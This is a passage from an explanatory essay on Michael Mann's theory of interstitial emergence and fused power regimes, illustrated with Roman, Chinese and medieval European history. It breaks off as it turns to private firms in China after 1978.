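# Interstitial emergence: how new networks undermine concentrated power, and what AI may change

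## What is interstitial emergence, and what is a fused power regime?

Interstitial emergence is the sociologist Michael Mann's term for the growth of new networks of people between and around the organizations that already hold power. An interstice is a gap, which for Mann means any area of social life that established organizations do not control well enough to prevent independent organizing. His standard example is the European bourgeoisie, the town-based class whose members built a capitalist economy inside a feudal order. Mann thinks much large-scale change begins this way, often with effects nobody intended. If he is right, rulers who wanted to stay in power permanently would have to close these gaps, and it is an open question whether artificial intelligence could help them do it.

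Mann (1986) introduced the term "interstitial emergence" in the opening chapter of *The sources of social power*, which grew into a four-volume history of power from prehistory to 2011. He arrived at the idea by objecting to the word "society".

### "Social, but not societal"

Mann denies that any society is a single thing with edges and parts, though people talk about French society or industrial society as if it were. He calls human beings "social, but not societal, animals", meaning that they need relations with one another but not a single bounded whole that contains all those relations.

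A 2014 blog post, *Interstitial Emergence*, reprints the pages in which Mann makes the case, going through human needs one at a time. People who want partners and children form families and deal with other families. To eat, they produce and trade, usually with a different set of people. Some of them worship together. Some, probably the younger men, form armed bands, and then need others to feed and equip them. To settle disputes without constant fighting, they set up courts with a limited area of competence. Mann sees no reason why all these relations must join the same people across the same territory, and he thinks that in practice they rarely have. On this view, what we call a society is a place where several networks happen to overlap. Ralph Schroeder, who co-edited a book of essays on Mann, writes in his *Introduction* that Mann's most famous statement is that societies consist of "multiple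 overlapping and intersecting networks of social power".

### The four sources of social power

Mann singles out four types of network as the main bases of power. In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (2012), he defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do.

Ideological power rests on people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, as when members of a congregation give up their Sunday mornings and part of their income out of faith. Economic power rests on the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. An employer exercises it when setting workers' shifts. Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, which in Mann's scheme only states do, for example by issuing driving licences. Military power is organized lethal violence. Armies have it, and so does a gang that collects protection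 money from the shops on a street.

Most social theorists fold military power into political power, and Mann has had to defend separating them. The idea came to him partly from the nuclear arms race. His friends on the left explained it as a struggle between capitalism and communism, but to him it looked more like older rivalries between great powers. In 1986 he defined military power as concentrated "coercion". He later replaced that word with "lethal violence" because he decided it was too weak, since it would also cover a worker threatened with dismissal or a priest cowed into silence by his bishop. His main argument for the separation is that feudal levies, merchant companies with private armies and most guerrilla forces have fought without belonging to a state.

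Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* stresses that these four networks matter because they are the most useful ways of organizing people, whatever those people want. Holders of one kind of power can turn it into another, as when the rich buy political influence or a church raises an army. Schroeder concludes that an idea has no effect unless a network or organization carries it. On this view, even widespread discontent is not yet a new network.

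### Kinds of power

An organization's power can also be extensive or intensive. Extensive power organizes large numbers of people over a wide territory, while intensive power draws a high level of commitment from those involved. A long-distance trade route is extensive but requires little commitment from each trader, whereas a monastery is intensive but may operate only within its own valley. Mann thinks organizations are most powerful when they have both.

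Power is authoritative when someone gives commands and others knowingly obey, as in an army. It is diffused when it spreads without a commander. When flour gets more expensive, for example, market pressure leaves a baker little choice but to raise the price of bread, though nobody orders it. People often experience this pressure as natural. In volume 2 of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann argues that two developments had transformed the West by 1800: a revolution in warfare, which worked mainly through authoritative power, and the rise of capitalism, which worked mainly through diffused power. The distinction matters for gaps because diffused power has no commander for a ruler to arrest.

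Two further terms apply only to states. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) defines despotic power as the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with the groups they rule. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. He illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's Red Queen (actually the Queen of Hearts) shouting "off with his head". Anyone she could see was in mortal danger, but people out of her sight were fairly safe.

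Historical despots were in much the same position. The Chinese emperor in principle owned the whole of China and could do as he liked with anyone in it. But Mann estimates that an army in the ancient Near East could march only about 60 to 75 miles without local supplies, and that the limit stayed below 100 miles until the eighteenth century. Emperors therefore ruled through local notables, whose help they needed. A modern tax office, by contrast, can take its share of a wage before the worker sees it, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850. Yet the elected politicians above that office cannot simply kill or expropriate their opponents. Crossing the two kinds of state power gives him four ideal types, pure cases that real states only approach:

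| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

### How new networks outrun old institutions

Mann's 1986 argument starts from people's goals. People want food, safety and meaning, and they build networks to get them. These networks depend on one another. A system of production needs some shared understanding of who owns what, a way to settle disputes, and somebody to defend it. So people turn their relations into stable organizations and rules, which Mann calls institutionalization. He concedes that this pulls the separate networks together. The further it goes, the more the result resembles the unitary society whose existence he denies.

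Institutionalization is not complete, because people keep pursuing their goals after the rules have set. They extend the networks that serve those goals directly, and the institutions lag behind. Sometimes the result is an open challenge to the existing order. At other times, people create relations between and around the old institutions that affect those institutions in ways nobody intended or foresaw. Mann uses the word "interstitially" for this unplanned route, but not strictly. In the third volume he writes that transcendent ideologies, belief systems that recruit across existing power networks and build networks of their own, also break "interstitially" through existing institutions. His examples include the green movement and fascism, and fascists certainly meant to challenge the existing order. It is therefore safest to treat unintended effects as common in interstitial emergence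 but not as part of its definition.

The division of labour keeps the process going. Some people produce food, while others teach doctrine, command troops or administer law, and each group gains some control over the means it works with. Specialists then develop those means in their own directions. Mann regards the division of labour as the most permanent feature of institutionalization, so institutionalization gives people the means to separate the networks even as it joins them.

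Mann's 1984 article describes how conquering empires paid their lieutenants in land and their officials in the fruits of office, but these agents kept "disappearing" into the surrounding society and taking the state's resources with them. Writing also spread beyond state control. It began in Mesopotamia's temple storehouses, where scribes recorded who owned and owed what, and it long remained inside the state bureaucracy. By about 1000 BC, when simpler alphabetic scripts had become common, its main pioneers were traders, village priests and loosely federated peoples such as the Phoenicians and the Greeks, so a technique that had supported despots now helped their rivals. Mann thinks that states generally fail to keep control of their own logistical inventions. He adds that techniques also move from society to the state, since the Soviet state used surveillance and accounting methods similar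 to those that capitalist firms had pioneered.

The argument about specialists holds only as long as rulers need them and cannot supervise everything they do. For most of history, both conditions were so obviously met that nobody had reason to state them.

Mann builds here on two predecessors. Karl Marx held that the forces of production keep outgrowing the established relations between classes and so create new classes. Gaetano Mosca, an Italian political theorist, argued that a ruling class can be unsettled by a new source of wealth, but also by a new religion, a new current of ideas or a rise in the practical importance of knowledge. He saw history as a conflict between dominant groups, who try to monopolize political power and pass it on to their heirs, and new forces rising from below. Mann keeps Marx's idea of outgrowing and Mosca's variety of causes, but rejects the picture he finds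 in both, of classes or elites rising and falling within a single society.

Marx's own description of the bourgeoisie did not fit that picture. He said it emerged in the "pores" of feudal society. As Mann retells it, townspeople linked up with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, and treated the resources of all these groups as commodities to buy and sell. So some of the people who joined them already had a comfortable place in the old order. These dealings created two overlapping networks. One filled the territory of a medium-sized state, and the other spread much further, into what the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein called the "world system". On Mann's reading, the bourgeoisie "created new societies" rather than taking over an existing one.

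Mann originally described social change as coming in intermittent bursts. In a preface to the 2012 edition, he refined this account, describing each burst as several chains of causes coming together. Some of the chains are new and interstitial, while others come from deep-rooted institutions, such as capitalism, that also keep changing, but much more slowly. This makes it harder to credit a new network with the fall of an old regime, because one also has to ask what was happening inside the regime in the meantime.

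### Fused power regimes

Mann (2013) writes in his *Preface to the new edition* of the second volume that the four networks "overlap, intersect, entwine, and sometimes fuse". In a fused power regime, one organization controls all four sources of power. It runs the economy, commands the armed forces, governs the territory and decides which beliefs people may organize around. The Soviet state is Mann's example of economic and political power fusing, though the label "fused power regime" is not his. In *The Soviet alternative, 1918–1945* (2012), he recounts how the Bolsheviks seized the state, abolished capitalism, introduced one-party rule and "sidelined" religion.

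"Sidelined" is weaker than "abolished", and fusion is always a matter of degree. This sets the idea apart from Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski's older theory of totalitarianism. As The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* summarizes it, totalitarian regimes sought a complete monopoly of power, with an official ideology, a vanguard party and control over mass communications, the military and the economy. A regime can seek all of that and get only some of it, so we have to ask how firmly its rulers hold each source of power and how far down their control reaches. An emperor who claims everything in his realm but can't enforce that claim in a distant village leaves very large gaps in his control.

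Mann's "authoritarian" type comes closest to a fully fused regime. In such a state, all significant power passes through the official chain of command, and rival groups can neither evade it nor stand apart from it. Schroeder's summary credits Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union with both despotic and infrastructural power. Mann says that the two states "tend towards" the type, and that they probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for their despotic powers. Neither mobilized its population in the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did. Schroeder omits this qualification, which matters because it allows for gaps in even the most concentrated regimes on record.

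In the same article, Mann asks what would happen if one state acquired all the instruments of control that are elsewhere divided among governments, firms, churches and charities. In agrarian empires, the power that rulers gathered at the centre kept leaking back out, and the question was whether a modern state could keep it. The Soviet Union could control its provincial agents in a way no earlier state had, and its factions fought one another at the centre because they could not organize outside it. Mann offers no solution and suggests that finding one might take a longer historical view than his generation's. The Soviet Union ended seven years after the article, but this does not settle the matter by itself, because a regime can fall for reasons that have little to do with gaps.

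His later statements sound more confident. In the 1986 passage, Mann concludes that societies "have never been sufficiently institutionalized to prevent interstitial emergence", a claim about the historical record. In the 2012 preface, he writes that power organizations "can never be entirely institutionalized", a claim about what is possible. He has evidence for the historical claim, but the record cannot establish the stronger one, least of all for techniques of control that no past ruler possessed. The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the preface, where Mann tells critics who want him to test general laws that only banal propositions hold across all societies, and that he offers a model instead.

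Even the stronger claim, that some gap always remains open, does not imply that a regime will fall. A network may form in a gap and die there, or the regime may absorb it and survive, often in altered form. The network may also strengthen the state, as happened in western Europe, where capitalists wanted protection and law, and states came to govern with them and usually in their interest. To bring a regime down, the members of a new network would normally have to organize more people, more tightly or over a wider area, than their opponents can, which Mann calls organizational outflanking.

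## How does a network in the gaps become strong enough to challenge a regime?

Mann first used organizational outflanking to explain why people so rarely challenge their rulers. Subjects far outnumber rulers and many have good reason to be angry, yet most obey. Mann attributes this to organization rather than to fear or a belief that the rulers have a right to rule. Alraies (2024), in *Outflankers Or Outflanked?*, quotes his 1986 claim that the "few at the top" can "keep the masses at the bottom compliant" through institutionalized laws and norms. The masses lack a collective organization with which to resist, and they already live and work inside organizations that other people control.

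*States, Ancient and Modern* (Mann, 1977) argues that high transport costs kept peasants in the Roman Empire and imperial China from dealing with one another over long distances. A peasant could reasonably carry goods to trade only within four or five miles. A price edict of the emperor Diocletian implied that transport doubled the price of a wagonload of wheat over 300 miles. When famine struck Antioch, the second city of the Roman East, in AD 362–3, the emperor Julian had to use his army to bring grain from districts only 50 and 100 miles away. A peasant near Antioch and another in Bithynia, in what is now north-western Turkey, paid taxes to the same emperor but had no occasion to deal with each other. Mann borrows Marx's comparison of French peasants to potatoes in a sack, which are all alike but unconnected. Workers under capitalism, by contrast, affect one another's wages across whole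 countries, and they have formed trade unions wherever capitalism has developed.

Landlords in the two empires were not much better at uniting. They lived largely off their own estates and bought luxuries from merchants and craftsmen, so they traded little with one another. The Roman Senate lasted as long as the Empire but never successfully challenged an emperor. In his 1984 article, Mann adds that a central state can concentrate its resources against any one group even when it has fewer resources overall. An emperor could therefore defeat his subjects one group at a time, even if he would have lost to all of them together.

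Historians of these empires often remark that peasant revolts were rare. Mann warns that revolts may have gone unrecorded, since the people who could write had little wish to write about the discontent of those below them.

Stewart Clegg, an organization theorist, took up Mann's idea in 1989 and asked what stops the outflanked from resisting. According to Alraies's summary, some of them lack knowledge. They may not know the rules, what is on the agenda, or even that a contest is going on. They may be isolated and not know that others share their grievances. Or they may know about one another but still be divided, for instance by a complicated division of labour or an employer's ban on discussing pay. Clegg remarks that those in charge can arrange time and space to "render one group of subordinates invisible to another". Other people know enough to resist but judge that resistance would leave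 them worse off than submission, a judgement that depends partly on how many others they expect to join them.

These obstacles call for different remedies. A pamphlet can cure ignorance, but someone who reads it alone at home is still isolated. People can also become isolated without anyone intending it. Alraies cites research on workplace bullying in which confidentiality rules meant to protect staff also cut off the person who had complained.

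The concept of outflanking doesn't require that managers outflank their subordinates, though most of the studies in Alraies's review assume that they do. One study allows that an organization with inferior technology may outflank its rival through better local knowledge. Another treats outflanking as the product of a particular situation. If that is right, the positions can be reversed, and a network formed for a different purpose may begin to reverse them, because people who meet to trade or pray also find out who else is unhappy.

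### Compulsory cooperation

The members of a new network rarely have to build everything themselves, because rulers have often built much of it for them. Mann explains how with the idea of "compulsory cooperation", which is also the subject of a chapter in his 1986 book. The term comes from Herbert Spencer, a Victorian sociologist who contrasted "militant" societies, run from the centre like an army, with "industrial" ones, in which people cooperate through voluntary exchange. Mann rejects much of Spencer's theory, including the claim that warfare created the first states, but he keeps the idea that forced cooperation can be productive and extends it to farming.

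Before industry, producing more usually meant making people work harder. It was easiest to force people to work harder where they were concentrated, as on irrigated land, plantations, building sites and in mines. Conquest gave a central command the troops to do this. The army and the officials then spent what they had taken, and they kept the roads safe enough for strangers to trade. Mann calls the wider economic effects "military Keynesianism", after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued that government spending can raise output across an economy.

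Mann thinks that even Roman peasants were better off inside the Empire than outside it. At its height the Empire supported a larger population than Europe would have for 700 years after its fall. But the benefits were indirect: a peasant got nothing tangible in return for his tax, and he gained from order and sound money only if everybody else paid too. The powerful also found the state useful, so no strong group wanted to get rid of it, and its rulers could then use their central position against the people who had supported it.

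Taxation itself connected distant producers and buyers, a point Mann takes from the historian Keith Hopkins. Rich provinces such as Spain, Egypt and Asia Minor paid taxes in money, most of which the government spent in Italy and on the frontier armies. To earn the money back, the provinces had to sell food and goods to the places where it had been spent.

The 1977 article focuses on what coercion achieved. In 1984 Mann added that this success undermined the regimes, because the agents who kept slipping away into society then had more to take with them. Booty and coinage also began as state property and later became private, which he defines here as "hidden". The techniques were just as useful to their new owners. Coins, for example, are as useful to traders as to tax collectors, and Mann finds virtually no technique of power that necessarily belongs to the state.

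He concludes that large concentrations of private property normally come partly from the break-up of successful despotic states. So while some gaps are places that rulers never reached, others open because rulers reached a place, built something useful there, and then could not keep it to themselves.

Roman emperors tried to keep control of transport. By the fourth century AD, shippers had to belong to a guild controlled by provincial prefects. Anyone who inherited certain land became a shipper, though some heirs bribed their way out. The prefects paid shippers less than it cost to carry the state's goods and made up the difference with legal privileges, above all exemption from expensive duties in local government. On land, the state owned the transport system, including its staging posts, horses and carts, and kept it basically intact until the fall of the Empire. A ruler willing to bear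 the expense could therefore keep control of some techniques for a long time.

Mann said in the 1977 article that he had done no primary research for this argument and had examined only Rome and China in detail. In 1984 he also acknowledged that the break-up of an empire sometimes brought social collapse, leaving little for anyone to inherit.

### From an unmet need to rulers' dependence

Mann nowhere lays out the growth of a network as a fixed series of steps, so the order below is a reconstruction from his cases. A real network might skip a step or take two at once. The Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright called Mann's talk of "entwining" sources of power "pretty slippery" and said that it often leaves the causal story "a bit opaque". His note appears in *Interrogations #2 with EOW comments* (2002), a collection of memos by James Benson and other students in his seminar, with his annotations.

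A network in the gaps begins with something people want that existing organizations don't provide. In the later Roman Empire, many farmers wanted protection from the tax collector. Diocletian, who ruled from 284 to 305, doubled the army and the bureaucracy to hold off barbarian attacks, and paid for them by taxing people who already had barely enough to live on. Land went out of cultivation. Men who had been free placed themselves under the patronage of local landowners, who could keep the imperial collectors away. They were trying to keep enough grain to survive, and nothing suggests they meant to weaken the Empire.

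A network that reaches beyond one local area usually spreads by using what the regime provides. Roman traders used imperial coins and law, and sailed seas safe enough for much larger ships than before. China's rulers also provided a uniform calendar and standard weights and measures. At this stage, the network's members need the regime more than it needs them. When imperial authority broke down in early twentieth-century China, for example, the salt trade collapsed and people went short of a basic part of their diet.

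To become less vulnerable, a network's members need records, credit, trust and discipline that don't depend on officials. The spread of writing beyond the state's scribes shows how this can begin. A merchant with his own ledger can lend to people he rarely sees and keep track of who has paid. If the courts won't help him, he can at least warn other merchants about a defaulter.

Discipline is harder to establish, because trade alone requires little commitment. In Mann's Roman cases, people with class grievances organized widely only by joining an army or a religious movement that already had some discipline. Both had drawbacks. A peasant soldier could plunder the cities in a civil war, but he had to obey a commander who was almost certainly a rich landowner. The Donatists, a dissenting Christian movement in Roman North Africa, may have wanted to redistribute wealth, though scholars disagree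 about this, and any social aims they had were mixed with regional separatism.

A network is harder to destroy when part of it lies beyond the rulers' reach. Trade and belief can cross the borders where a state's authority stops. Rulers' control also varies within those borders. Mann distinguishes the small areas near troops and main roads, where soldiers could control everyday behaviour, from the much larger area where rulers could only demand tribute and send an expedition if it failed to arrive. In a wide belt between the two, rulers could punish what they noticed but could not watch daily life. Networks would presumably grow most easily there. The passage reprinted in *Interstitial Emergence* describes people "tunneling ahead" towards their goals and becoming most visible only once they have formed a rival to one of the main power networks.

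Finally, rulers may come to depend on the network. Roman and Chinese emperors depended on landlords for taxes. Landlords generally controlled the draught animals, mills and local irrigation that farmers needed, so they could take a share of the harvest partly in exchange for these. An imperial official had little to offer farmers locally and had to rely mostly on threats. Mann argues that despotic power grows when people come to need what a state provides and then cannot control it. The reverse also seems true. If rulers need what a network provides and cannot control it, its members gain power over them.

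This kind of power lasts only while rulers have no substitute. An emperor who won a cheap war could live on plunder for a time and do without some of his taxes. Rulers can also balance one group against another. In one of Mann's examples, the Prussian state dealt with groups that all needed it but could not capture it. It used the Junkers, a declining class of landlords, to hold on to autocratic power while the middle and working classes were growing.

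### Four outcomes

A network strong enough to challenge a regime may replace it, bargain with it, or be absorbed or suppressed by it. The boundaries between these outcomes are not sharp.

In China, four peasant rebellions went on to found new dynasties. They typically began as radically egalitarian movements that attacked both landowners and officials. Their leaders came from the fringes of the educated class and organized through secret societies. To spread beyond their own districts, the rebels needed the gentry, who had private armies and wider contacts. The founder of the Ming dynasty waited for a good time to play down his movement's messianic message and court the gentry. His followers replaced a dynasty, but did so by adopting the imperial form of rule. Whether this counts as replacing the regime or being absorbed by it depends on whether "the regime" means the ruling family or the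 way the country was governed.

Foreign conquerors faced a similar problem. The Sha-To, a nomadic people with only 10,000 soldiers, conquered and ruled China in the tenth century. Mann says such conquerors usually could not displace the existing bureaucracy and gentry, because they could not govern without them. Defeating a government takes less organization than doing its work, so a network that can only defeat one will probably leave most of the existing power structure in place.

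In the western half of the Roman Empire, landlords and peasants worked together to evade the state rather than take it over, and no single organization replaced the Empire. As trade between provinces declined, estates became more self-sufficient and local lords took on the job of protecting the people around them.

Mann follows the historian A. H. M. Jones in arguing that the low level of organization of the barbarians who attacked the Roman Empire was their strength. They raided, disappeared and cared little if the Romans destroyed their homeland, so the usual mix of war, diplomacy and punitive raids could not contain them. Paying for defence wore the Empire down. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that challengers win by outflanking. It seems that opponents can also bring down a regime by making it cost more than its subjects can or will pay. Even then, few local populations welcomed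 the barbarians as liberators. The people of Italy did welcome the emperor Justinian when he reconquered the country, although he took a third of what peasant proprietors produced.

In a bargain, both sides survive as separate organizations and each gives something up. Mann's claim about trade unions is an example. He wrote in 1977 that the people who ran industry in every industrial country, capitalist or not, had needed to at least consult organized groups of workers. The only exception he knew of was Nazi Germany, which he thought had needed total war to support such complete repression. But consultation is a small concession, and the exception matters because Nazi Germany was one of the two states closest to a fused power regime.

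When a regime absorbs an organization that might otherwise have opposed it, the regime remains in charge. The Chinese gentry had no political assembly of their own, but they held posts throughout the imperial bureaucracy, especially after examinations in Confucian learning were introduced. Mann suspects that serving in the bureaucracy was the only effective way for landlords in a large ancient empire to organize as a class. The gentry gained a great deal of influence over how the emperor's orders were carried out, but they pursued their ambitions within his administration.

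The Romans suppressed most slave revolts. The rebels wanted to kill or enslave the estate owners and farm freely again, but their revolts were local and rarely spread to the peasants around them, who had different grievances. Spartacus led the most famous revolt, but Mann remarks that we can learn less from the sources about him and his followers than about how defeating him helped the political ambitions of Crassus, the Roman commander.

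### A model of growth and exposure

Some networks have to stay hidden until they are too large to crush. Their chances depend on how fast they recruit and how soon the regime discovers them. A simple model can make this clearer. The model is this report's own illustration and does not come from Mann or Clegg.

Suppose a network starts with n₀ members and grows at a steady rate g, so that when it has n members it gains recruits at a rate of g × n a year. Each member also adds a small yearly risk, h, of an exposure that destroys the whole network, for instance by confiding in an informer or losing a list of names. With n members, the total yearly risk is h × n.

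At that size, finding one more member takes about 1/(g × n) years. The risk that the network runs in the meantime is h × n multiplied by 1/(g × n), which comes to h/g. The n has dropped out. A large network is in more danger each day than a small one, but it needs fewer days to find its next recruit. Every additional member therefore adds the same amount of risk, and growing from n₀ to N members adds up to h(N − n₀)/g. The chance of getting there without a fatal exposure is

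P = exp(−h(N − n₀)/g)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

With g = 0.5, a group of 10 people grows by about 65% a year and takes just under 14 years to reach 10,000.

| Yearly risk per member (h) | Chance of reaching 10,000 members |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 82% |
| 0.0001 | about 14% |
| 0.001 | about 2 in a billion |

A tenfold improvement in detection makes a conspiracy that would probably have succeeded likely to fail, and a second tenfold improvement makes success practically impossible. About half of the total risk comes in the final doubling, from 5,000 to 10,000 members, which takes less than a year and a half, while under 1% comes during growth from 10 to 100 members. So rulers in this model don't need to catch conspiracies while they are small, provided they can still destroy a large one when they find it.

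For a given starting size and target, the chance of success depends only on the ratio h/g, so doubling the growth rate helps a network exactly as much as halving the risk per member. Faster growth can therefore offset better detection, but it may have to be much faster. In the middle row of the table, doubling g from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of success from 14% to about 37%. Getting back to 82% would take g = 5, or almost 150-fold growth every year. A group that vets its recruits could hardly grow that fast, and one that stops vetting them will let in more informers, which raises h. If h rises in proportion to g, the chance of success stays the same.

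The accumulated risk would fall by about half if the network needed 5,000 members instead of 10,000. The number needed presumably depends on who the members are, since a few thousand people whose work the rulers cannot do without may be able to bargain long before a much larger number of farmers could.

The model leaves out separate cells. If 100 groups of 10 people, unknown to one another, each tried to grow to 100, any one group would have about an 84% chance of succeeding even at the highest risk in the table, because a single exposure would destroy only that group. But this plan needs 1,000 people to begin with, and the groups would be isolated in the sense Clegg describes. To act together they would have to make contact, and an investigator who had found one group could use each contact to find another.

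The model also treats every exposure as fatal, but members may escape abroad, replace an arrested leader, or win sympathy from people who first hear of them through a trial. And it assumes that rulers destroy every network they discover, when they sometimes leave one alone. Roman emperors knew who the great landlords were and tolerated them because they needed the taxes. Better detection would not have changed this policy.

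## Did merchants and private firms weaken the regimes they grew up in?

Medieval kings tolerated self-governing towns because they wanted the money, much as Roman emperors tolerated great landlords. Mann took his main example of interstitial emergence from these towns, but they are an easy test of the idea because the lords above them were weak and often at war with one another. Private business in China after 1978 is a harder test because it began inside the Chinese Communist Party's fused power regime.

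### How towns came to govern themselves

Trade in western Europe picked up strongly in the eleventh century. Henri Pirenne's *Medieval Cities* (1925, reissued in 2014), the classic account, argues that long-distance merchants gathered in a few favoured places, often outside the walls of a castle or an abbey, and came to govern themselves there. The local lord had good reason to let them stay, since he could charge them tolls and rents.

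Merchants also needed quick justice, because a trader who meant to leave in the morning could not wait weeks for a manorial court. Markets therefore acquired special rules and judges. The anarchist writer Peter Kropotkin argued in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that self-government in many towns grew out of this special jurisdiction, once the lord had ceded it to the town. Kropotkin was looking for examples of people managing without a state, but the link between markets and courts doesn't depend on his politics. Collective-action.info's *Merchant guilds* describes how guilds in Italy had their own courts and how merchants living abroad took their disputes to a local consulate.

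In some towns the inhabitants went further and swore to defend one another. Members of these sworn communes bound themselves to their equals rather than to a superior, as vassals did, and this alarmed many churchmen. At Laon in northern France, the townspeople paid their bishop and the king to accept a commune. In 1112 the bishop decided to abolish it. According to Guibert of Nogent, a local abbot who detested communes, the citizens offered King Louis VI 400 pounds to keep it and the bishop offered him 700 to end it. Louis sided with the bishop. The citizens rebelled and killed the bishop, whom they found hiding in a barrel. Their commune did not survive the revolt, but in 1128 Louis granted Laon a new charter, which he called an "institution of peace".

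A charter typically replaced arbitrary dues with fixed payments and allowed the town its own court. Some charters also weakened lords' hold on their peasants. The customs of Newcastle under Henry I allowed a peasant who had lived in the town as a burgess for a year and a day to stay there free of his lord. Rulers who needed cash for a war were often willing to sell such rights, and walls helped townspeople defend them.

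The founders of these governments were not always outsiders. *Wickham, Sleepwalking into a New World*, by michaelgheller, quotes the historian Chris Wickham's comparison of the cities of northern and central Italy in 1050 and 1150. In 1050, aristocrats, soldiers and clergy ran the cities as part of a hierarchy under the king or emperor. By 1150, consuls who changed every year governed fifty or more cities, hardly any of which recognized a superior more than nominally. Yet the consuls may well have come from the same families as the earlier rulers. In England, too, rich townsmen bought country estates, and archaeologists have found the remains of hunting falcons among the merchants' and craftsmen's houses at Coppergate in York. Wickham's title refers to his view that the Italian elites created a new kind of government without quite realizing it, which fits Mann's emphasis on unintended effects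 better than it fits the picture of a new class rising against an old one.

### The Lombard League

The cities of northern Italy had to defend their new governments against the emperor Frederick Barbarossa. At the Diet of Roncaglia in 1158, he reclaimed the regalia, the crown's rights, including tolls, coinage and the appointment of magistrates. Milan resisted, and Frederick starved it into surrender in 1162. Neighbouring cities that had their own quarrels with the Milanese eagerly helped him demolish it.

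Those neighbours soon found Frederick's officials expensive. In 1167 several of them, including Milan's old enemy Cremona, formed a sworn league and helped the Milanese return and rebuild. They allied with Pope Alexander III, whom Frederick refused to recognize, and in 1168 they founded a fortified town to block the emperor's routes and named it Alessandria after the pope. The league's army, in which Milan's infantry was prominent, defeated Frederick at Legnano in 1176. He made peace with the pope the next year and agreed to a six-year truce with the cities.

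The Peace of Constance, in June 1183, turned the truce into a settlement. The cities kept the regalia they customarily exercised inside their walls. For rights outside the walls, they could submit to an inquiry or pay the emperor 2,000 marks of silver a year. They could choose their own consuls, build fortifications and keep their league. In return, the consuls had to receive their office formally from the emperor or, in some cities, from the bishop. The citizens had to swear loyalty to the emperor and renew the oath every ten years, and anyone could appeal to him in a lawsuit worth more than 25 pounds. This was a bargain in the terms used earlier, because Frederick kept the cities in his empire but gave up running them.

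Frederick had fought with serious handicaps. His main support lay across the Alps, his most powerful vassal refused to send troops for the campaign of 1176, and the pope supported his enemies and gave them legitimacy. A ruler without these problems might have divided the cities again, as Frederick had done in 1162. His grandson Frederick II beat a revived League in battle in 1237 but failed to take Brescia the following year, and imperial rule in Lombardy never recovered after his death in 1250.

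The citizens of Milan soon lost their independence. The Visconti family took control of the city in 1277, and in 1395 Gian Galeazzo Visconti bought the title of duke from the German king. A network that escapes one regime can provide the basis of another, and Mann's theory does not rule this out.

### Mann's account of Europe

Mann treats towns as part of a much larger story, which he tells in four chapters of his 1986 volume, three titled *The European dynamic* and one titled *European conclusions*. He describes mid-twelfth-century Europe as an "acephalous", or headless, federation of villages, manors and small states. Its farming was already unusually inventive, but most of that inventiveness stayed local and outsiders hardly noticed it.

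Long-distance trade needed some guarantee that strangers would honour contracts and refrain from robbery. No state could provide this across Europe, but Mann argues that the Church partly did, an effect he calls "normative pacification". Belonging to the same religious community gave people some shared expectations of one another, more through ritual than doctrine. Lords could hold their land by force without much help from a king, and kings were too weak to seize what merchants made. Domhoff quotes Mann's claim that by the time trade was flourishing, between 1150 and 1250, merchants and artisans had institutions "with an autonomy unparalleled in other civilizations".

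Mann originally called Christendom the one "necessary" cause of Europe's later rise. In his 2012 preface, he concedes that this was wrong and names two necessary causes, intense competition among many groups and the Christian norms that kept it from becoming a war of all against all. He adds that a Christendom "with more teeth" might have stifled the competition. So he thinks merchants did best under an authority strong enough to make strangers trustworthy but too weak to tell merchants what to do. He also admits that he underestimated Europe's links with Islam and Asia. Merchants who traded with Muslims could not have relied on Christian ritual to keep the trade honest.

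In Mann's account, kings gradually took over regulation from the late twelfth century. They first guaranteed rights and privileges, then coordinated more of the activity in their territories, though local lords kept much of their independence. Mann ends this phase in 1477 with the collapse of the duchy of Burgundy, the last great feudal alternative to the centralized state. After that, the state increasingly organized a ruling class. It remained small for a long time, and Mann estimates that its functions involved less than 1% of national wealth as late as 1505.

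Merchants helped this happen by lending kings the money for larger armies. They wanted protection from bandits and petty rulers, and sometimes a war that would open a market. Warfare was also changing. Between 1302 and 1315, infantry with spears or pikes defeated mounted knights in a series of battles, starting at Courtrai, where militias from the Flemish cloth towns destroyed a French army. Nobles who could no longer rely on their own cavalry turned to the state for protection, and heavy guns later made their castles much less useful. The textbook chapter *Expanding Trade Networks* concludes that the growth of commerce generally favoured kings at the expense of the landed nobility.

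Merchants therefore weakened one part of the regime, the lords, but strengthened another, the monarchs. Strong monarchs then had less reason to tolerate independent towns. When Ghent rebelled against a tax in 1539, Emperor Charles V took away its privileges and made its leading citizens beg for pardon with nooses round their necks.

Merchants also restricted who could compete with them. In most European towns, anyone who wanted to practise a trade needed a licence from the relevant guild. Some economic historians defend merchant guilds, arguing that they could hold a ruler to his promises by organizing a boycott if he robbed a member. *Social Capital and Collusion* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2003) questions whether this benefited society as a whole and develops a rival model in which, as its title suggests, merchants' solidarity could also serve collusion. By about 1500, the towns were themselves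 established organizations, and new networks were growing around them. Entrepreneurs in England and the Low Countries avoided the guilds by moving work to the countryside, where no single city could enforce its rules.

All this supports Mann's claim that networks grow in gaps, but it is weak evidence on whether they can undo a fused power regime, since medieval Europe had none. *Why Europe* describes how the conflict between popes and secular rulers in the eleventh century left kings caught between townsmen, nobles, clergy and rival rulers, and fatally weakened the Holy Roman Empire. The Italian communes took advantage of that weakness more than they caused it. Mann also admits to a "teleological bias", meaning he reads medieval history with industrial capitalism in view. He has reasons for this, but it encourages him to look for what helped merchants and to spend less time on what might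 have stopped them.

### Private firms in China

In 1978, state and collective enterprises produced nearly all of China's industrial output. The Communist Party controlled the army, the banks, the courts, the press and the only legal trade unions. Its leaders then let farming households sell part of what they grew and allowed small family businesses. Until 1988, a private business could not legally employ more than seven people. Many larger ones disguised themselves by registering as collectives, which the Chinese called "wearing a red hat".

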